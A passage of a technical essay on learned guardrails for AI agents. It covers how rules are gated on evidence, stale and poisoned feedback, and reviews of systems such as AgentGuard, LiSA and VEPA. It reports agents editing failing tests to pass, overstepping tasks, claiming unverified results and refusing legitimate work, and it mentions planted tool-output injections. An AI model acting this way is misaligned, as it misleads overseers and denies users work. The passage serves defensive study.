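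The operator must also record how likely each case was to be reviewed. Suppose a rule refuses 200 actions, and eight people complain, all about refusals that were mistakes. A reviewer checks 24 of the other 192 at random and finds two more mistakes. Pooling the reviews gives ten mistakes in 32 cases, or 31%. But each randomly chosen case represents eight refusals, so the better estimate is 8 + 2 × 8 = 24 mistakes in 200, or 12%. This weighted estimate is sensitive to individual cases, since one more mistake among the 24 would raise it by four percentage points. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) weights labels in a similar way but caps each weight at four.

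Comparing several decision-makers can fill some of the gaps without new reviews. Lakkaraju and colleagues rely on some decision-makers being more lenient, so that outcomes exist for cases a stricter one would have refused. A company whose departments have different guardrail rules could do the same, except for actions that every department blocks. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes methods that presume a bad outcome if several decision-makers consistently reject a case. That presumption may be fair for experienced professionals who judge separately, but it is circular for guardrails that have copied the same rule.

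### Old evidence

Even correct, independent and complete labels can go out of date. The company might hire new auditors, give the agent a new tool, or move its file exchange to a secure portal.

A long record can then keep a bad rule in force. Suppose a rule has 100 supports and no contradictions, and a change in the company's work makes it wrong half the time. Under the Wilson threshold with λ = 0.8 and *z* = 1.96, the rule would typically stay in force for 36 more cases, 18 of them wrong. With 1,000 old supports, it would stay in force for more than 560 cases.

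*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in agent memories. The memories store answers so that a model can skip several steps of reasoning, but the facts behind those answers later change. The paper compared vote-counting methods modelled on the existing systems ExpeL and ACE with a counter designed to detect change. At the end of the test, the vote counters still used about half of the same 156 outdated memories, while the change detector used 2%.

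The change detector differs in two ways. Its score can't fall below zero, so a long run of successes can't offset later failures. It also gives failures more weight. Suppose a sound memory fails 5% of the time and an outdated one 25% of the time. A failure is then five times as likely from the outdated memory, while a success is only slightly more likely from the sound one. Zhou and colleagues take the logarithms of these ratios and calculate that one failure should count as much as about seven successes. With these weights, the detector finds the change in 41 uses, 5.7 times faster than a counter with equal weights and a similar false-alarm rate. The right weight depends on the quality of the labels, and would fall to about four if 10% of them were flipped.

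Another method is to discount old cases gradually. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* tests estimates that reduce the weight of past labels by 5% with each new batch. If a guardrail applied that discount after every case, its record could never be more precise than 39 equally weighted cases, so a rule's Wilson lower bound would not exceed 0.91 even after years without an error. A limit of 0.95 requires at least 73 cases, so a rule could reach it only if the discount were below about 2.7% per case. *Belief Memory* (2026) finds that an agent's performance depends on the rate at which it discounts early memories.

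If the operator knows when something changed, it is better to restart the count for only the affected rules. After a restart, a rule that rarely applies can be out of force for a long time. Suppose relevant changes occur at random about once a year and a rule needs 16 clean cases after each one. A rule with 200 labelled cases a year would collect them in a month, so about 92% of the actions in its scope would occur while the rule was in force. A rule with ten cases a year would need 19 months, and only 20% of the actions in its scope would occur while it was in force. Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this limit for memories that can be judged only by their own checked results. When the tolerated risk is small, no method that stays within it can do substantially better.

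For rules stored as text, the operator must also make sure the old version is deleted. In one test in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), the memory system LightMem retrieved only the outdated memory in 71% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 12%.

### Deliberately false reports

Someone may also file false reports on purpose, to get a harmful action allowed or legitimate work blocked. New rules are the easiest to influence because each report is a large share of their record. Under the same Wilson threshold, one false contradiction would disqualify a rule with 16 correct decisions out of 16, while a rule with 188 out of 200 would still qualify after 20.

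A company can miss such an attack if it checks only the overall share of false labels. If 20 of its 1,000 labels are false, the error rate is 2%. Those 20 would do little damage if they were spread across 50 rules, but if they all concerned one new rule, they could be the only labels it has. Nguyen and colleagues tested false feedback aimed at a single category of risk but left stronger defences against it to future work.

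A limit on evidence per source makes this kind of influence harder. If each person can contribute at most two labels to a rule's record, 16 supports must come from at least eight people. This also helps with linked cases. The limit works only if one person can't easily open several accounts, and it can delay good rules. In a department of nine, nearly everyone would have to encounter the problem before the guardrail could act on it, even if only one employee deals with the auditors and knows what they need.

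Defences against false reports can slow a guardrail's response to change. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), one type of agent memory adds a rule only after evidence from two episodes, but waives this requirement when something explicitly invalidates an existing rule. A guardrail with this exception would drop outdated rules quickly, but a single false report could also remove a rule that protects the payroll.

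When feedback unexpectedly contradicts a rule, it is safer to collect more evidence before changing the rule. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* describes a selector that switches between classifiers as conditions change and reserves part of its labelling budget for periodic audits. After a surprising result, the selector briefly requests up to five labels per batch, and it tests a switch before keeping it. For a guardrail, a trusted reviewer could label a random sample of recent actions within the rule's scope. Someone filing false reports could still trigger the review, but could not choose which cases the reviewer sees.

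## Rules drawn too widely or too narrowly from a few incidents

The calculations so far apply to a rule whose wording is already fixed. But a few incidents fit many different rules, so whoever proposes a rule has to decide how far to generalise. When the competing rules have identical records, we can't choose between them by counting.

### Three rules for the same three reports

Any of these rules would have stopped all three of the accounts department's leaks:

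- **Wide:** refuse to send a spreadsheet to an outside address.
- **Narrow:** refuse to send payroll files to former employees, lists of unpaid balances to customers, or draft budgets to suppliers.
- **With an exception:** refuse to send a spreadsheet to an outside address unless the recipient is on the finance director's list of firms entitled to see the accounts.

The wide rule and the narrow rule each have three supporting observations and no contradicting ones, so every bound and threshold gives the same result for both. But when the auditors ask for their files, only the wide rule blocks them.

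Suppose again that the agent receives 200 requests for outside spreadsheets in a year, of which 50 are leaks, and that six of those leaks match the narrow rule's exact combinations. The rule with an exception stops 46 leaks, misses four in which a listed firm gets the wrong file, and blocks four requests from a new adviser who isn't on the list yet.

| Rule | Leaks stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
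|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 50 | 150 | 25% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Narrow | 6 | 0 | 100% | 12% | 0.21 |
| With an exception | 46 | 4 | 92% | 92% | 0.92 |

The precision of a rule that refuses actions is the share of its refusals that are correct, which equals its true accuracy, θ. Recall is the share of all harmful actions that the rule stops. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

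The narrow rule has a perfect θ but lets 44 of the 50 leaks through. Because θ covers only the actions within a rule's scope, an acceptance threshold on θ can reject rules that are too wide but not rules that are too narrow. A system that favours rules that pass the threshold will therefore tend to collect narrow ones.

A narrow rule leaves the company no worse off than before, because the base guardrail still applies to every other case. But the wide rule has a higher F1 score than the narrow one, even though it would halt the audit.

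Overly wide rules are also easier to detect than overly narrow ones. If someone labelled randomly chosen requests within the wide rule's scope, there would be about a 0.1% chance that the rule was right on the first five. The narrow rule applies only six times a year, so collecting the 16 clean cases that the Wilson threshold requires would take more than two and a half years.

None of the three reports mentions a list of entitled firms. A language model may have learned that companies have auditors, which gives it an advantage over a program that has only the reports, but it still has to identify this company's auditors.

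### Rules that rest on few training cases

Machine learning researchers met this problem decades before AI agents. Many programs that learn from examples produce a list of alternative conditions, and a case belongs to the category if it meets any of them. Each alternative is called a disjunct, and its size is the number of training examples it classifies correctly. *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* (Holte, Acker and Porter, 1989), the standard reference, drew attention to the poor accuracy of disjuncts that cover few training examples.

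Later studies found the same pattern in many data sets. *Small Disjuncts*, a summary of this research, gives an example from votes in the US Congress, where the smallest disjuncts made 20% of the correct classifications on test data but over 90% of the errors. If the program had been right 95% of the time overall, its small disjuncts would have been wrong at least 19% of the time and the others less than 1%.

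A disjunct's size depends on how many training cases support it, not on how many requests it applies to. The wide spreadsheet rule applies to 200 requests a year, but it would count as a small disjunct because only three cases support it.

Some small disjuncts describe real but rare cases, so deleting all small disjuncts would lose those cases too. *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* shows that when a field contains rare cases, wrong labels, attribute errors, missing attributes and the size of the training set can all make small disjuncts less accurate than large ones. Missing attributes seem especially relevant to guardrails. If the log records a recipient's address but not the recipient's relationship to the company, no program can learn from it that auditors differ from other recipients.

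### Permissions inferred from sparse logs

A rule that allows actions can also be too wide, and this mistake is harder to notice. Companies have long used policy mining software to infer access rules from logs of who opened what. Researchers have recently started to use language models for this, as in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025). ABAC stands for attribute-based access control, in which rules refer to attributes such as a person's department instead of naming individuals.

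Suppose nine people in the accounts department share a drive with 40 folders, which makes 360 combinations of person and folder. The log contains 30 combinations, all authorised. The rule "accounts staff may open any folder on the drive" has been right all 30 times, and the exact 95% lower bound on its accuracy is 0.90. But the log contains no information about the other 330 combinations. Perhaps nobody tried to open the personnel folder because everyone knew it was private.

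People are entitled to open many files that they haven't needed yet, so a miner has to grant some permissions that no one has used in the log, and it is hard to decide how many.

*Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs* (Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin, 2018) addresses this problem with an algorithm called Rhapsody. According to Cotrini Jimenez's 2019 thesis, *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, Rhapsody was the first algorithm guaranteed to find exactly the rules that are significant, reliable and succinct. Unicorn, a later method described in the same thesis, performed better.

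*The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) expresses the tradeoff as a score for the miner to minimise, which is the sum of three terms. One penalises complicated policies, one encourages generalisation, and one penalises policies that authorise too many requests not found in the log. How heavily to weigh the last term depends on how much harm an unneeded permission could do, which can't be determined from the log.

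Cotrini Jimenez also points out that people usually notice quickly when they lack a permission they need, but that excess permissions are a bigger problem because some people may exploit them. An operator who waits for complaints will therefore hear about overly strict rules but miss those that allow too much.

A quick way to find gaps in the evidence for a rule is to divide its scope into parts and count the cases in each. The wide spreadsheet rule fits all three observed cases, but the recipients in those cases were a former employee, a customer and a supplier. None of the cases involved an auditor, a bank or a tax adviser, though the rule covers them too.

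### A rule from every incident

AIR, the incident-response system of Xiao and colleagues, generalises from one incident at a time. After the agent copied one sensitive file, for example, AIR blocked all plans to copy files from system directories into user folders. This protects other sensitive files, but it would also stop the agent from copying a harmless file, such as the one that stores the computer's time-zone setting.

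AIR uses detection rules to recognise incidents after they happen and guardrail rules to block similar plans later. The model running the agent always writes the guardrail rules. Developers wrote the detection rules for the main experiment, and GPT-5 wrote them for another experiment after seeing three developer-written rules and some sample tasks. The table shows how often AIR produced a guardrail rule that prevented the same incident. The percentages include incidents that AIR failed to detect, so some are below the 95% that Xiao and colleagues report.

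| Agent | Incidents, developers' detection rules | Prevented later | Incidents, GPT-5's detection rules | Prevented later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 94% | 557 | 91% |
| Simulated household robot | 143 | 97% | 149 | 87% |
| Web browsing | 47 | 91% | 44 | 80% |

GPT-5's rules did nearly as well for coding but clearly worse for household tasks. Xiao and colleagues found that some of its rules were tied too closely to one example, while others were too abstract. For example, a rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave would miss other dangerous objects. A rule that a microwave may cause a fire doesn't identify any particular danger and leads to more false alarms.

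How widely a rule should be drawn also depended on how similar the incidents were. Developers needed only one detection rule for each of the 25 categories of coding risk, because the tasks within a category were similar, but two to five for each category of household hazard.

To test for false alarms, Xiao and colleagues gave AIR 50 safe household tasks that closely resembled dangerous ones, such as microwaving a potato rather than a fork. AIR mistook none of them for incidents, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the false-alarm rate for such tasks. The test is well designed, but it used the developers' detection rules, and it counted tasks that AIR flagged as incidents, not plans that the learned guardrail rules blocked.

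Xiao and colleagues also tested whether guardrail rules help beyond the incident that produced them. They sampled 100 coding tasks, 100 household tasks and 50 browsing tasks, and ran each sample three times. The first round had no guardrail rules. The second used the rules produced during the first, and AIR could add or revise rules after any new incident. The third used the updated set.

| Agent | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrail rules at the end |
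|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated household robot | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Web browsing | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules were enough for the coding agent's 54 incidents, so a typical rule must have covered several tasks. But the experiment doesn't show how the rules would perform on new tasks, because all three rounds used the same ones. Xiao and colleagues also didn't count false refusals in these rounds, so overly wide rules could have produced the same numbers as well-judged ones.

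### 461 failures and 15 rules

Dai and Wang tested their rules on new tasks and counted unnecessary refusals. Their system, AgentGuard, distilled 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules, an average of about 31 failures per rule. Each rule specifies when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, what to do instead, and the stage of work it concerns.

In one example, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug changed the failing test instead. The resulting rule applies when a task requires a fix to the source code and a test exposes the bug. The agent must then fix the code and rerun the test. It must not change the test to get around the failure unless the task explicitly includes correcting the test. A ban on editing tests would also have fitted the incident, but it would have blocked a lot of legitimate work.

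AgentGuard merges similar rules, but a general rule can absorb a specific one only if it covers the same cases, keeps the specific rule's exceptions, and doesn't restrict any additional legitimate behaviour.

Dai and Wang started with 642 failures from 382 tasks. They set aside 100 of the tasks for testing before writing any rules, then used the other 282 to write them. Each test task combined legitimate work with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. Claude Code, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each test task three times without the rules and three times with them, 600 runs in total.

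| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Whole task successful | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Abnormal actions included going beyond the task, damaging the repository and reporting results without evidence. Their rate was 42 percentage points lower with the rules (95% interval 33 to 52, accounting for repeated runs of each task). They occurred only without the rules in 41 tasks and only with them in three.

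The agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 58 of 300 runs with the rules and in none without them, an increase with a 95% interval of 13 to 27 percentage points. The fall in completed legitimate work is less certain, since its interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of three.

Not every such refusal means that a rule was too wide. Dai and Wang see the main remaining challenge as getting the agent to continue safely after a rule applies, instead of giving up on work it could still do. But the material used to learn the rules may also have contributed to the refusals, because each recorded failure came with one labelled abnormal action and no labelled examples of similar actions that were fine. A count based only on these labels could never show that a rule was too wide, just as the accounts department's reports couldn't show that the spreadsheet rule was.

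The three reviewers could tell which runs had used the rules, because the rules appeared in the records. They judged the runs independently and agreed closely (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), but knowing which runs used the rules could have biased them all in the same way. To explain the whole drop in abnormal actions, this bias would have had to affect about 127 of the 300 verdicts, which seems unlikely. It could more easily explain much of the 13-point gain in successful tasks.

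The results may not carry over directly to ordinary work. Every test task included a planted problem, so 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often the rules would cause unnecessary refusals on a normal day. All 600 runs also started from the same copy of one repository. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these errors, leaving the rules less to prevent.

### Learning from safe examples as well

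A system that also has labelled examples of safe behaviour can detect when a rule is too wide. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe *AUTOSPEC*, a system that starts with rules written by experts and edits them using both safe and unsafe examples. They used 191 traces, or recorded runs, of coding agents, 91 of them unsafe, and 100 traces of simulated household robots, 52 of them unsafe.

AUTOSPEC adds a condition or an exception when a rule flags a safe trace, and drops a condition or adds an alternative one when the rules miss an unsafe trace. It chooses the edit using inductive logic programming, which searches for the simplest combination of known properties that holds for the missed unsafe traces but not for the wrongly flagged safe ones. It keeps the best edit if it improves the score on the labelled traces, then repeats the process.

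In one of the paper's illustrations, a rule flags every network call. Nine safe scripts trigger it because they download software packages, so AUTOSPEC adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that steals credentials through another route, so AUTOSPEC adds an alternative condition for scripts that read credentials and contact an outside host. Nine traces support the exception, but only one supports the alternative. The preference for simple conditions reduces the risk of fitting that one trace too closely, but it can't show what future thefts will look like.

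Ma and colleagues report that the experts' rules for coding wrongly flagged 31 safe traces and missed one unsafe trace, while those for household tasks flagged no safe traces but missed 35 unsafe ones. AUTOSPEC narrowed the coding rules, raising F1 from 0.70 to 0.98, and widened the household rules, raising F1 from 0.49 to 0.93.

These scores probably don't come from new data. Ma and colleagues describe them as results on traces set aside for testing, but they are identical to the scores for the traces used to edit the rules. In the household test, the unsafe traces caught and missed also add up to 52, the total number of unsafe traces in the data set.

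In a separate, more convincing experiment, Ma and colleagues used a random 70% of the tasks to edit the rules and the other 30% to test them. On the test tasks, F1 was 0.96 for coding and 0.84 for household robots. The household figures are consistent with the rules catching 16 of 18 unsafe traces and blocking four of 12 safe ones. With so few safe traces, the true rate of false refusals could be much lower or higher than a third.

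*Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) builds a guardrail for conversations from 100 labelled examples, half harmful and half harmless. The system simulates further conversations based on these examples and uses its mistakes to broaden, narrow, add or delete rules. It also merges similar rules. It keeps a change only if F1 doesn't fall.

Lattice started with 23 rules and an F1 of 82%, and ended with six rules and 93%. Precision rose from 73% to 91% while recall rose only from 94% to 96%, so most of the improvement came from flagging fewer harmless conversations. On 652 new conversations, F1 was 91%, compared with 87% for NeMo Guardrails, a widely used toolkit, and 66% for Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. Building the rules took 46 minutes and cost about $20.

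The drop from 93% to 91% is small, so the rules clearly generalize within this collection of conversations. But half of the test conversations were harmful, which makes precision much higher than it would be in most deployments. At 90% precision and 93% recall, the rules flagged about 34 of the 326 harmless conversations, or 10%. If only one conversation in 100 were harmful, about 8% of the conversations flagged by the same rules would be harmful.

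The published results for both systems don't show how performance depends on the number of examples, which is the most important question in a cold start. Ma and colleagues report no results by number of traces. Broadhurst and colleagues used 100 conversations throughout and list other training sizes as future work. It is therefore unclear whether ten examples would have worked almost as well or produced something useless.

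### Exceptions and matched cases

An operator with only a few incidents can still collect allowed cases, and the most informative are those that closely resemble the incidents. In an earlier example, three incidents shared five irrelevant features by chance, and each feature suggested a false rule. A random legitimate email has each feature with probability one half, so on average it contradicts half of the rules. A legitimate email that matches an incident in everything but the recipient has all five features, so it contradicts all five rules.

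In the accounts department, the best matched case would be the same draft budget sent to the auditors at their request. It would contradict the wide rule and suggest that the recipient matters more than the type of file. A staff member could describe this case from memory on the day of the first leak, without waiting for the auditors to request the budget.

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises the software around an agent, including its prompt, rules and limits on tools, after studying what went wrong in earlier runs. Each entry in its rule bank gives the rule's trigger, the action to take, the reason, a description of the harmful pattern, an exception for harmless cases (a "benign exemption"), and references to the runs that support the rule. A separate safety memory stores lessons from failures that persist after repeated revisions, and pairs blocked cases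 with allowed ones.

In one example, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app on their phone. The agent searched for apps, opened the app store and tried to install one. The original rules stopped the installation, but none specifically covered acquiring apps. After this failure, the system added a rule that blocks the agent from getting apps for the user but lets it recommend and compare them and explain how to use the official store. A broader rule against requests that mention downloads would have blocked the recommendations too.

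The example also shows how much a boundary depends on the labels. In the benchmark, installing the app is labeled unsafe, but the user had asked for it, and another company might label the same run a success. A matched case can show which difference separates allowed actions from forbidden ones, but someone still has to decide which actions to allow.

Qu and colleagues revised the system on 15 tasks and tested it on 185 others, both normally and under several kinds of attack, such as instructions planted in a tool's output. With no defence, 34.6% of attacks succeeded. The original version cut this to 8.6%, and the revised version to 5.5%. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack also rose, from 33.5% to 47.6%. The system accepted changes in only five of its rounds, because each change had to improve safety without making the agent less useful.

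Restoring individual parts to their original versions gives some idea of what each contributed:

| Version | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Unsafe behaviour without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| Fully revised | 5.5% | 47.6% | 19.8% |
| Revised, with the original rule bank | 6.4% | 47.2% | 19.8% |
| Revised, with the original safety memory | 7.7% | 40.7% | 26.4% |

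The memory of paired cases made more difference than the learned rules, which made little. This fits the idea that matched cases help, but the evidence is weak. The memory differs from the rule bank in other ways, Qu and colleagues didn't test it with the allowed cases removed, and GPT-5.5 both proposed the revisions and judged the results.

Recording exceptions doesn't guarantee that a system will find the right ones. AgentGuard's rules had a field for exceptions, but its agent still refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs. An exception also needs its own evidence, because it is in effect a small rule that allows actions. If the accounts department exempted "auditors" after one legitimate request, anyone who could pass for an auditor by email might get the payroll file. It would be safer to limit the exception to the auditors' confirmed addresses and the files they need, and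 to widen it as more requests arrive. LiSA similarly adds local rules where a broad one would cover conflicting cases.

When somebody rewrites a rule, the operator can check which past cases fall within the new scope and count again, provided the guardrail has kept the cases and not just the totals. The operator can use even the cases that influenced the new wording to see immediately if the revision would block the auditors or let a known leak through.

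## Two guardrails that hold a rule back until evidence builds up

LiSA (Kim et al., May 2026) and VEPA (Nguyen et al., later in 2026) are learned guardrails that count the cases behind each rule and hold the rule back until its record is good enough. Four Google researchers worked on both. LiSA gives the rules that pass to a language model as advice, while VEPA lets them decide actions on their own.

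### LiSA: rules as advice

LiSA adds a memory of rules to a base guardrail, which is a small language model that allows or refuses each proposed action. At the end of each day, the system receives the cases that the guardrail got wrong, with the right answer for each. A larger model reads these cases and writes up to three broad rules, each with a recommended decision. One rule allows people in confidential jobs to share event schedules and other public information, as long as they disclose nothing personal or proprietary.

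A broad rule can influence decisions only if it passes this gate:

5% quantile of Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) ≥ 0.55

With a uniform prior, this means there is at most a 5% chance that the rule's true accuracy is below 0.55. For a rule with *s* supports and no contradictions, the 5% quantile is 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1)). Four supports give 0.549, just below the threshold, and five give 0.607.

Some groups of cases are too mixed for any broad rule to work well. Of the accounts department's 200 yearly requests for outside spreadsheets, 150 are legitimate and 50 are leaks. The best single decision is to allow them all, which is wrong 50 times a year, so finer rules can prevent at most 50 errors a year. Kim and colleagues prove that splitting a group can lower the overall error rate by at most the group's share of all traffic multiplied by the share of its rarer label. Splitting therefore gains nothing when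 every case in the group has the same right answer.

LiSA therefore searches its past reports for groups of cases that are close in meaning but have different right answers, and writes a pair of local rules for each group. In one group, the question was whether to tell others about events that a man named Ben had attended. Sharing was usually appropriate if the event was a public lecture or an interfaith dialogue, and inappropriate if it involved a fringe group with radical beliefs. The local rules point the guardrail to that difference.

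Local rules don't have to pass the gate. A group needs only two cases, one with each label, so a single wrong label next to a correct one can create a pair of local rules.

When a new action arrives, LiSA retrieves at most two broad rules, two local rules and five similar past cases. The guardrail's model judges whether each one applies before making its decision, so a spreadsheet rule that passed the gate might do no harm if the model recognised that it shouldn't apply to the auditors. If LiSA finds no local rule and no broad rule that has passed the gate, the base guardrail decides alone.

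### What LiSA's gate added

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of labelled scenarios. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ concern privacy, and AgentHarm concerns harmful tasks for agents. The guardrail received 50 cases a day for ten simulated days in the privacy tests, and 60 a day for five days in the AgentHarm test. After each day's update, the researchers scored it on cases it never learned from, 500 for each privacy set and 116 for AgentHarm. They repeated the test with five random seeds.

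They compared LiSA with the base guardrail alone and with three other ways of learning from mistakes:

- AGrail, which Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AGrail*, built from two copies of a language model. One copy revises a stored safety checklist, and the other deletes checks that it considers redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate work. AGrail doesn't count how often a check has been right.
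- Synapse, which stores corrected cases and shows the model similar ones.
- ReasoningBank, which Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, designed to turn an agent's successes and failures into short lessons. It adds every new lesson to its memory without waiting for more evidence.

The scores below are macro F1 for the last day, averaged over the three sets. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for refusals and the F1 for allowed actions, so false refusals and false allows both lower it.

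| Method | Correct labels | 10% of labels flipped | 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Base guardrail alone | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

General lessons helped much more than stored cases when the labels were correct. When a fifth of the labels were flipped, ReasoningBank lost two thirds of its gain over the base guardrail, because one wrong report could become a lesson that affected many later decisions. LiSA lost less than a third of its gain.

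Kim and colleagues tested an adapted version of ReasoningBank. In the original, Ouyang and colleagues had their agent learn from both successes and failures, but the simulated feedback in this test contained only failures. The adapted version is in effect LiSA without the gate and the local rules.

Removing LiSA's parts one at a time shows what the gate contributed when every label was correct. The spread is the standard deviation across the five seeds.

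| Version | F1 | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Full LiSA | 0.962 | 0.013 |
| Without the gate | 0.959 | 0.025 |
| Without local rules | 0.931 | 0.021 |
| Without either | 0.925 | 0.038 |

The gate changed the average by only 0.003, less than the 0.011 gap between ReasoningBank and LiSA without either part, which are supposed to be nearly the same system. The gate did halve the spread between runs. With only five runs per version, chance alone would produce such a large difference in spread nearly a quarter of the time, but the gate also narrowed the spread when the local rules were missing and when labels were wrong.

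The gate made more difference when some labels were wrong. With 20% of labels flipped, LiSA scored 0.854 without a gate, 0.883 with a gate on raw accuracy and 0.917 with a gate on the Beta quantile. If the five runs of each version are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the Beta gate's gain is about 0.01 to 0.12 over no gate, and −0.01 to 0.08 over the raw-accuracy gate. Comparing the runs seed by seed might be more precise.

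There is fairly good evidence that some kind of gate helps, and suggestive evidence that it should take short records into account. Kim and colleagues did not test a simple minimum of five supports, which would block most of the same rules.

The flipped labels were also unusual. LiSA receives only cases that the guardrail got wrong, and there are only two possible labels, so flipping a label makes it match the guardrail's own decision. The result is, for example, a report that the guardrail should have allowed an action it did allow. A simple filter could delete every such report. In an office, a false report would more often be a complaint about a correct decision, which the filter would not catch.

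When labels were correct, the quality of the model that wrote the rules mattered more than the gate. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the rule writer lowered F1 from 0.962 to 0.915. Kim and colleagues warn that a weaker model can write brittle or overly broad rules, which affect many decisions before the next update.

### Where LiSA's counts come from

LiSA treats all of a day's reports as one group and starts each new broad rule written from them with the group's counts of supports and contradictions. A report supports the rule if its correct answer matches the rule's recommended decision, and contradicts it otherwise.

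At the base guardrail's average score, 50 cases would produce about nine mistakes on the first day. Suppose eight were false refusals and one was a false allow. Every new rule that recommends "allow" would start with eight supports and one contradiction and pass immediately, even if it concerned event schedules and most of the reports concerned medical records. If the mistakes were split five to four, the same rule would fail, however good it was.

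So a rule can pass without being tested on any new cases. Its starting record partly measures whether the guardrail's mistakes that day were all in the same direction.

Merging can inflate the counts further, because LiSA combines rules with similar wording and adds up their supports and contradictions. If two rules written from the same three reports are similar enough to merge, the merged rule has six supports from only three reports, and it passes.

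This seems to have happened in the experiments. The rule about sharing public information ended with 170 supports and two contradictions. None of the three simulations had more than 500 cases, and even without learning, the guardrail would have got only about 90 of 500 wrong. LiSA must have counted some reports more than once, unless it also recorded feedback that Kim and colleagues don't describe.

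If all three reports arrived on the same day, the accounts department's spreadsheet rule would start with three supports and a quantile of 0.47, so the gate would hold it back. Two more leaks would let it through, even if nobody had yet tested it on a legitimate request. One complaint from the auditors would then lower the quantile to 0.48 and remove the rule from the prompt. LiSA's low threshold lets rules in early, when they have so few supports that one contradiction can remove them.

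### VEPA: rules with authority

VEPA converts each proposed action into a typed event, a record with fixed fields such as the actor, the kind of data, the recipient and the authorisation. Each field takes its value from a fixed list. A language model fills in the fields that the software can't read directly, and enters "unknown" if the log doesn't contain the answer. VEPA's rules test these fields; for example, a rule might block any action that sends confidential data to an external recipient.

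After each round of feedback, a language model proposes changes to the rules. It can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge them. An ordinary program then checks that every rule uses valid fields and values, and that no two rules can give opposite decisions on the same event. It finds these conflicts by looking for any combination of field values that would satisfy both rules, even if no such event has occurred.

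Suppose one rule forbids sending financial data outside the company, and another allows sending files to auditors. An event with financial data and an outside auditor would match both, so the program would reject this set of rules before any such event occurred. The language model would then have to add an exception to the first rule. It can do so only if the fixed list of recipients includes auditors. VEPA can't add new fields or values, so some distinctions may be impossible to express.

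A rule that allows files to go to anyone who is "not a competitor" would also cover recipients whom the parser couldn't identify, unless the rule also excludes the value "unknown". The instructions to the language model include a warning about this.

VEPA evaluates up to 30 proposals per round. It gives each valid proposal one score for how well it fixes recent mistakes and another for how well it preserves earlier correct decisions. It then chooses the proposal whose lower score is highest. A proposal with scores of 0.70 and 0.95 would beat one with 0.90 and 0.60, because its lower score is 0.70 rather than 0.60.

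This check makes the rules consistent but not necessarily correct, so VEPA also requires evidence before it activates a rule. It estimates the rule's error rate from a Beta(1 + *c*, 1 + *s*) distribution, where *c* is the number of contradictions and *s* the number of supports, and keeps the rule active only while the median is at most 5%. A rule needs 13 supports if it has no contradictions, about 32 if it has one, and about 51 if it has two. A single contradiction therefore deactivates a rule with 13 supports until it gets about 19 more.

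If no active rule covers an event, VEPA abstains and a language model can decide instead. That model receives the rules as context but can't overrule an active one.

### VEPA's results

Nguyen and colleagues used recorded agent runs from ASSEBench-Safety, ASSEBench-Security and ATBench, which together contain 3,293 labelled cases. In each round, VEPA decided a batch of new cases and then received the labels for a random half of them. The researchers repeated each test with the cases in five different orders.

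Nguyen and colleagues compared VEPA with LiSA, AGrail, a language model without memory, and two much older methods for learning rules. One is the Hoeffding tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions about them. It adds a question only when the Hoeffding bound indicates, at a chosen confidence, that the question separates the labels better than the next best one. Domingos and Hulten, in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*, calculate that choosing between two questions whose scores differ by a tenth of the scale takes 380 cases, with a 0.1% risk of error. They designed the method for databases that gain millions of records a day, where cases are plentiful and computing time is scarce. For this baseline, Nguyen and colleagues cite *Extremely Fast Decision Tree* (2018), which introduced a variant that learns faster from the same stream and can revisit its earlier choices.

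The other method is RIPPER, from Cohen's *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (1995). According to university lecture notes titled *RIPPER*, it writes a rule from two thirds of the cases, then checks the rule against the remaining third and removes conditions that don't help. But it ranks rules by raw accuracy, so a rule that was right in its only case beats one that was right in 1,000 of 1,001 cases.

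In the main test, the researchers mixed all three collections and varied the share of labeled cases. The table gives the macro F1 after the final round.

| Cases labelled | Hoeffding tree | RIPPER | AGrail | LiSA | VEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

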